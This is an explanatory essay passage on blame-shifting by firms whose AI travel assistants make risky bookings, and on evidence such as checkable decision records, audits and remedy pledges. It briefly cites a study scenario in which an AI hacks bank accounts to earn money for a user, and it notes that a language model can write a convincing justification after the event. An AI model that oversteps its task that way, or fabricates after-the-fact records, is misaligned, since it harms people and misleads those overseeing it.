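Any of these excuses may be true, and "bad luck" is partly true of every reasonable bet that fails. That excuse becomes suspicious when the firm mentions luck only after losses. Suppose the assistant makes 200 bookings and 20 travellers miss their flights. If the firm calls the 20 misses bad luck, it shouldn't present the other 180 bookings as proof of the assistant's skill, since all 200 travellers took the same risk.

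Deflecting blame may not benefit those who do it. In 2004 Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens found that companies that attributed bad results to causes within their control had higher share prices a year later, though this may be because better-run companies are more willing to admit such things. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, also finds that most studies favour systems that take responsibility over systems that blame something else.

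### Blaming the traveller

A firm can also say, "You accepted the risk." That is fair if the traveller saw the 10% figure, understood the consequences of missing the connection and could have chosen the longer layover. If the only warning was a line in the terms of service, the firm is shifting blame.

Bystanders may still accept an AI's attempt to shift blame onto the user. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly towards someone. In every scenario, some found fault with that person, often for not understanding the AI's limits. Many asked why the person hadn't shut the AI down or switched to another model.

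The clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey, by contrast, gave the patient the least responsibility in all four versions of the story, even though each version stated that the patient had consented to the AI's use. They were considering prescriptions, whose risks patients can rarely judge for themselves. A traveller who had a clear choice between two itineraries would reasonably bear more responsibility.

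### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest operator takes the damage, which protects the technology and the people who built it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them poorly prepared.

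Stating the odds can make such a transfer of blame look reasonable. Suppose a company's travel coordinator has to approve 300 of the assistant's bookings in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds, and each booking lists its risk of a missed connection. After a missed flight, the company could truthfully report that a human saw the 10% risk and approved the booking, even though the coordinator had no realistic chance to check the figure or ask about the trip.

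Percentages can also protect a person from unfair blame, as the false-alarm rate did for the radiologist in Bernstein's first experiment.

People sometimes blame an AI more than the person using it. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) did so in a scenario where a user asked an AI to make money and it hacked bank accounts to get it. That is understandable because the user's request was innocent, but an AI can't compensate anyone.

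### Blaming the machine

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's mistake in a case that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal called the argument about the chatbot "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its site and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

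After its chatbot gave a customer false information, an airline tried to blame both the chatbot and the customer. Giving false information wasn't a reasonable bet, but a firm could use odds to deflect blame in the same way by saying, "The assistant estimated 10%, and you relied on it."

Blaming the machine can leave the victim worse off. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. About 36% gave some of it to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the blame again. One juror's answers for the leaked manuscript changed like this:

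| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 25% |
| Company that deployed the AI | 40% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – |

In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. The figure was 27% after allowing for the fact that the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. This matters because a victim's share of the fault usually reduces their compensation, and in some US states a victim who is half to blame gets nothing.

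EU law will ease this problem for some victims. Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU applies strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. But the rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone who only missed a flight.

AI systems may be less inclined than firms to make excuses. The models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* hardly ever blamed anything but themselves. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) planted a fault in a chain of AI agents working for different companies and asked the agents where it had started. With three companies in the chain, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time when the fault began in their own company and 44.3% when it began in another, but this apparent tendency to deflect blame disappeared once the study allowed for each agent's distance from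 the fault. A firm's wording and its instructions to the assistant therefore deserve at least as much suspicion as the model.

### An explanation that anyone could give

A firm whose assistant weighed the risk before booking would tell the traveller that it was only 10%. But a firm whose assistant took the first search result could look up the delay records afterwards and say the same. If both would say it equally often, the statement gives the traveller no reason to think better of the booking.

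Statisticians express this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the bet was sound. To update a belief, multiply the odds that the claim is true by the ratio. An explanation that a careless system could equally offer has a ratio of 1, so it should move nobody, however clear or sympathetic it is. (It may still help the traveller to understand the delay or plan the next trip.)

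A decision record can do better. Suppose that a record which supports the booking and survives checking exists for 95% of sound bets and 20% of unsound ones:

- If the firm produces the record, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75. A traveller who thought the bet equally likely to be sound or unsound should now be about 83% sure that it was sound.
- If the firm can't produce it, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 1 to 16. The same traveller should be only about 6% sure.

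A more suspicious traveller, who starts out 20% confident that the bet was sound, should be only about 54% confident after seeing the record. Their remaining doubt is reasonable, and the firm would need further evidence to persuade them.

The percentages are invented, but they show why the record has to be checkable. A language model can write a convincing record in seconds after the event. If careless firms did this and 90% of unsound bets had a record that passed the check, the ratio would fall to 1.06, and a passing record would raise a 50% belief that the bet was sound to only 51%. Times and prices that ordinary software saved before the booking, preferably with a copy outside the firm's control, are much harder to fake.

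The same test applies to the radiologist. The AI's false-alarm rate is the same whether the radiologist studied the scan or barely looked at it, so the rate is not evidence of care. It should affect only how heavily the overruled alarm counts against the radiologist. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result can be evidence of care if careful radiologists do it more often than careless ones.

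### Safeguards that a careless firm would find hard to copy

A safeguard is useful only if a careful firm can meet it more easily than a careless one. Stating the odds beforehand helps, because the firm can no longer choose a convenient figure after a decision goes wrong. But a careless assistant can print "10%" beside every booking, so one early estimate proves little. Estimates become useful when somebody compares many of them with what happened.

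The odds should also be specific to the booking. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people saw either a standard disclaimer about AI health advice or a more detailed account of its risks. The detailed account reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on the AI. A traveller told that "AI can misjudge connections" similarly doesn't learn when to rely on it. If told that "10 in 100 miss this connection, and the longer layover costs $300 more", they can weigh the risk against the price.

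Totals of wins and losses are much stronger evidence. Seeing 20 of 200 travellers miss their connections is about 1,500 times as likely with a true miss rate of 10% as with one of 20%. Seeing 2 of 20 miss them is only about twice as likely. The firm has to count every booking, including those nobody complained about, and let someone else check the count. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* suggests that totals may also persuade people more than stated odds do.

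But a good overall record can't prove that a particular booking was sound. If 190 of the 200 bookings were sound and 10 were careless, the traveller should start out 95% sure that theirs was sound, but the firm still has to check whether it was one of the ten. A traveller who mentioned a funeral and was still given the tight connection has good reason to think their booking was careless.

An outside reviewer can make that check. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound bets and 30% of unsound ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reviewer who approves everything to keep the firm's business has a ratio of 1. The firm can't multiply the reviewer's 3 by the record's 4.75 as if they were independent, because the reviewer will have relied on the same record.

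Reviewing all 20 misses at $500 each would cost $10,000, or $50 per booking, which is a third of the average $150 gain. Reviewing a random sample of bookings, plus any that a traveller disputes, would be cheaper.

Travellers shouldn't have to review decisions themselves, so a reply that triggers a review would be better than a link to the delay tables. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that institutions should be responsible for judging whether automated decisions are legitimate, while the people affected need a simple way to contest them. They compare leaving that judgment to individuals to cookie notices, which give people a formal choice but lead many to stop paying attention.

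Finally, the firm can promise a remedy that costs it something if its odds are wrong. Suppose it pledges $1,500 for every miss beyond the 28th in 200 bookings, since chance alone would seldom push the count higher at a true rate of 10%. The expected cost depends heavily on the true rate:

| True miss rate | Expected misses | Expected cost of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | about $100 |
| 20% | 40 | about $18,000 |

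The promise is evidence that the firm's estimate isn't too low, because a firm that knew its estimate was too low would expect the promise to be expensive. The evidence is weaker if the firm is rich enough not to care about $18,000, or if it hasn't tested its estimate and doesn't realise that it is wrong. The promise also does nothing for the first 28 people who miss a flight, so it can't replace a compensation fund that pays everyone.

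### Honest systems without good records

Strict requirements could punish honest systems. If a small firm's assistant weighed the risk properly but a storage fault destroyed the log, the traveller in the example above should be only 6% sure that the bet was sound. Large companies can afford archives and outside reviewers, so the requirements could also favour them over smaller competitors whose bookings are just as good.

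How much a missing record should count against a decision depends on how common records are. If only 50% of sound bets and 10% of unsound ones had records, a missing record would lower a 50% belief that the bet was sound to about 36%, not 6%. A missing record is therefore weak evidence while record-keeping is new, but it becomes more suspicious once keeping records is easy and normal. For a booking assistant, the record is only a few lines that software can save automatically.

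Without a record, the firm can't claim to have shown that the bet was sound, but a reviewer shouldn't conclude that it was careless either. US federal courts treat lost electronic evidence similarly. They can let a jury presume that the evidence was unfavourable if a party meant to keep it from the other side, but not if the party lost it through carelessness. For the missed connection, the firm could say, "We lost the log, so we can't tell whether the assistant weighed this risk." It could then offer other evidence, such as the airline's delay records or a rerun of the booking.

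When a log is missing, the traveller should usually get the benefit of the doubt, because only the firm could have kept it. Excusing every missing log would also be unfair to firms that keep good records, since they have to admit the mistakes their logs reveal and pay for them. If firms without logs owed nothing, the cheapest policy would be to keep no logs.

The objection is strongest for new systems. An assistant with only 20 bookings can't yet have a convincing track record, however careful it is, and demanding one would keep new firms out of the market. A new firm can still state its odds beforehand, save its reasons and accept an outside review. It can also start with bookings where a miss would do little harm, and describe its 10% as an estimate it hasn't had enough bookings to test.
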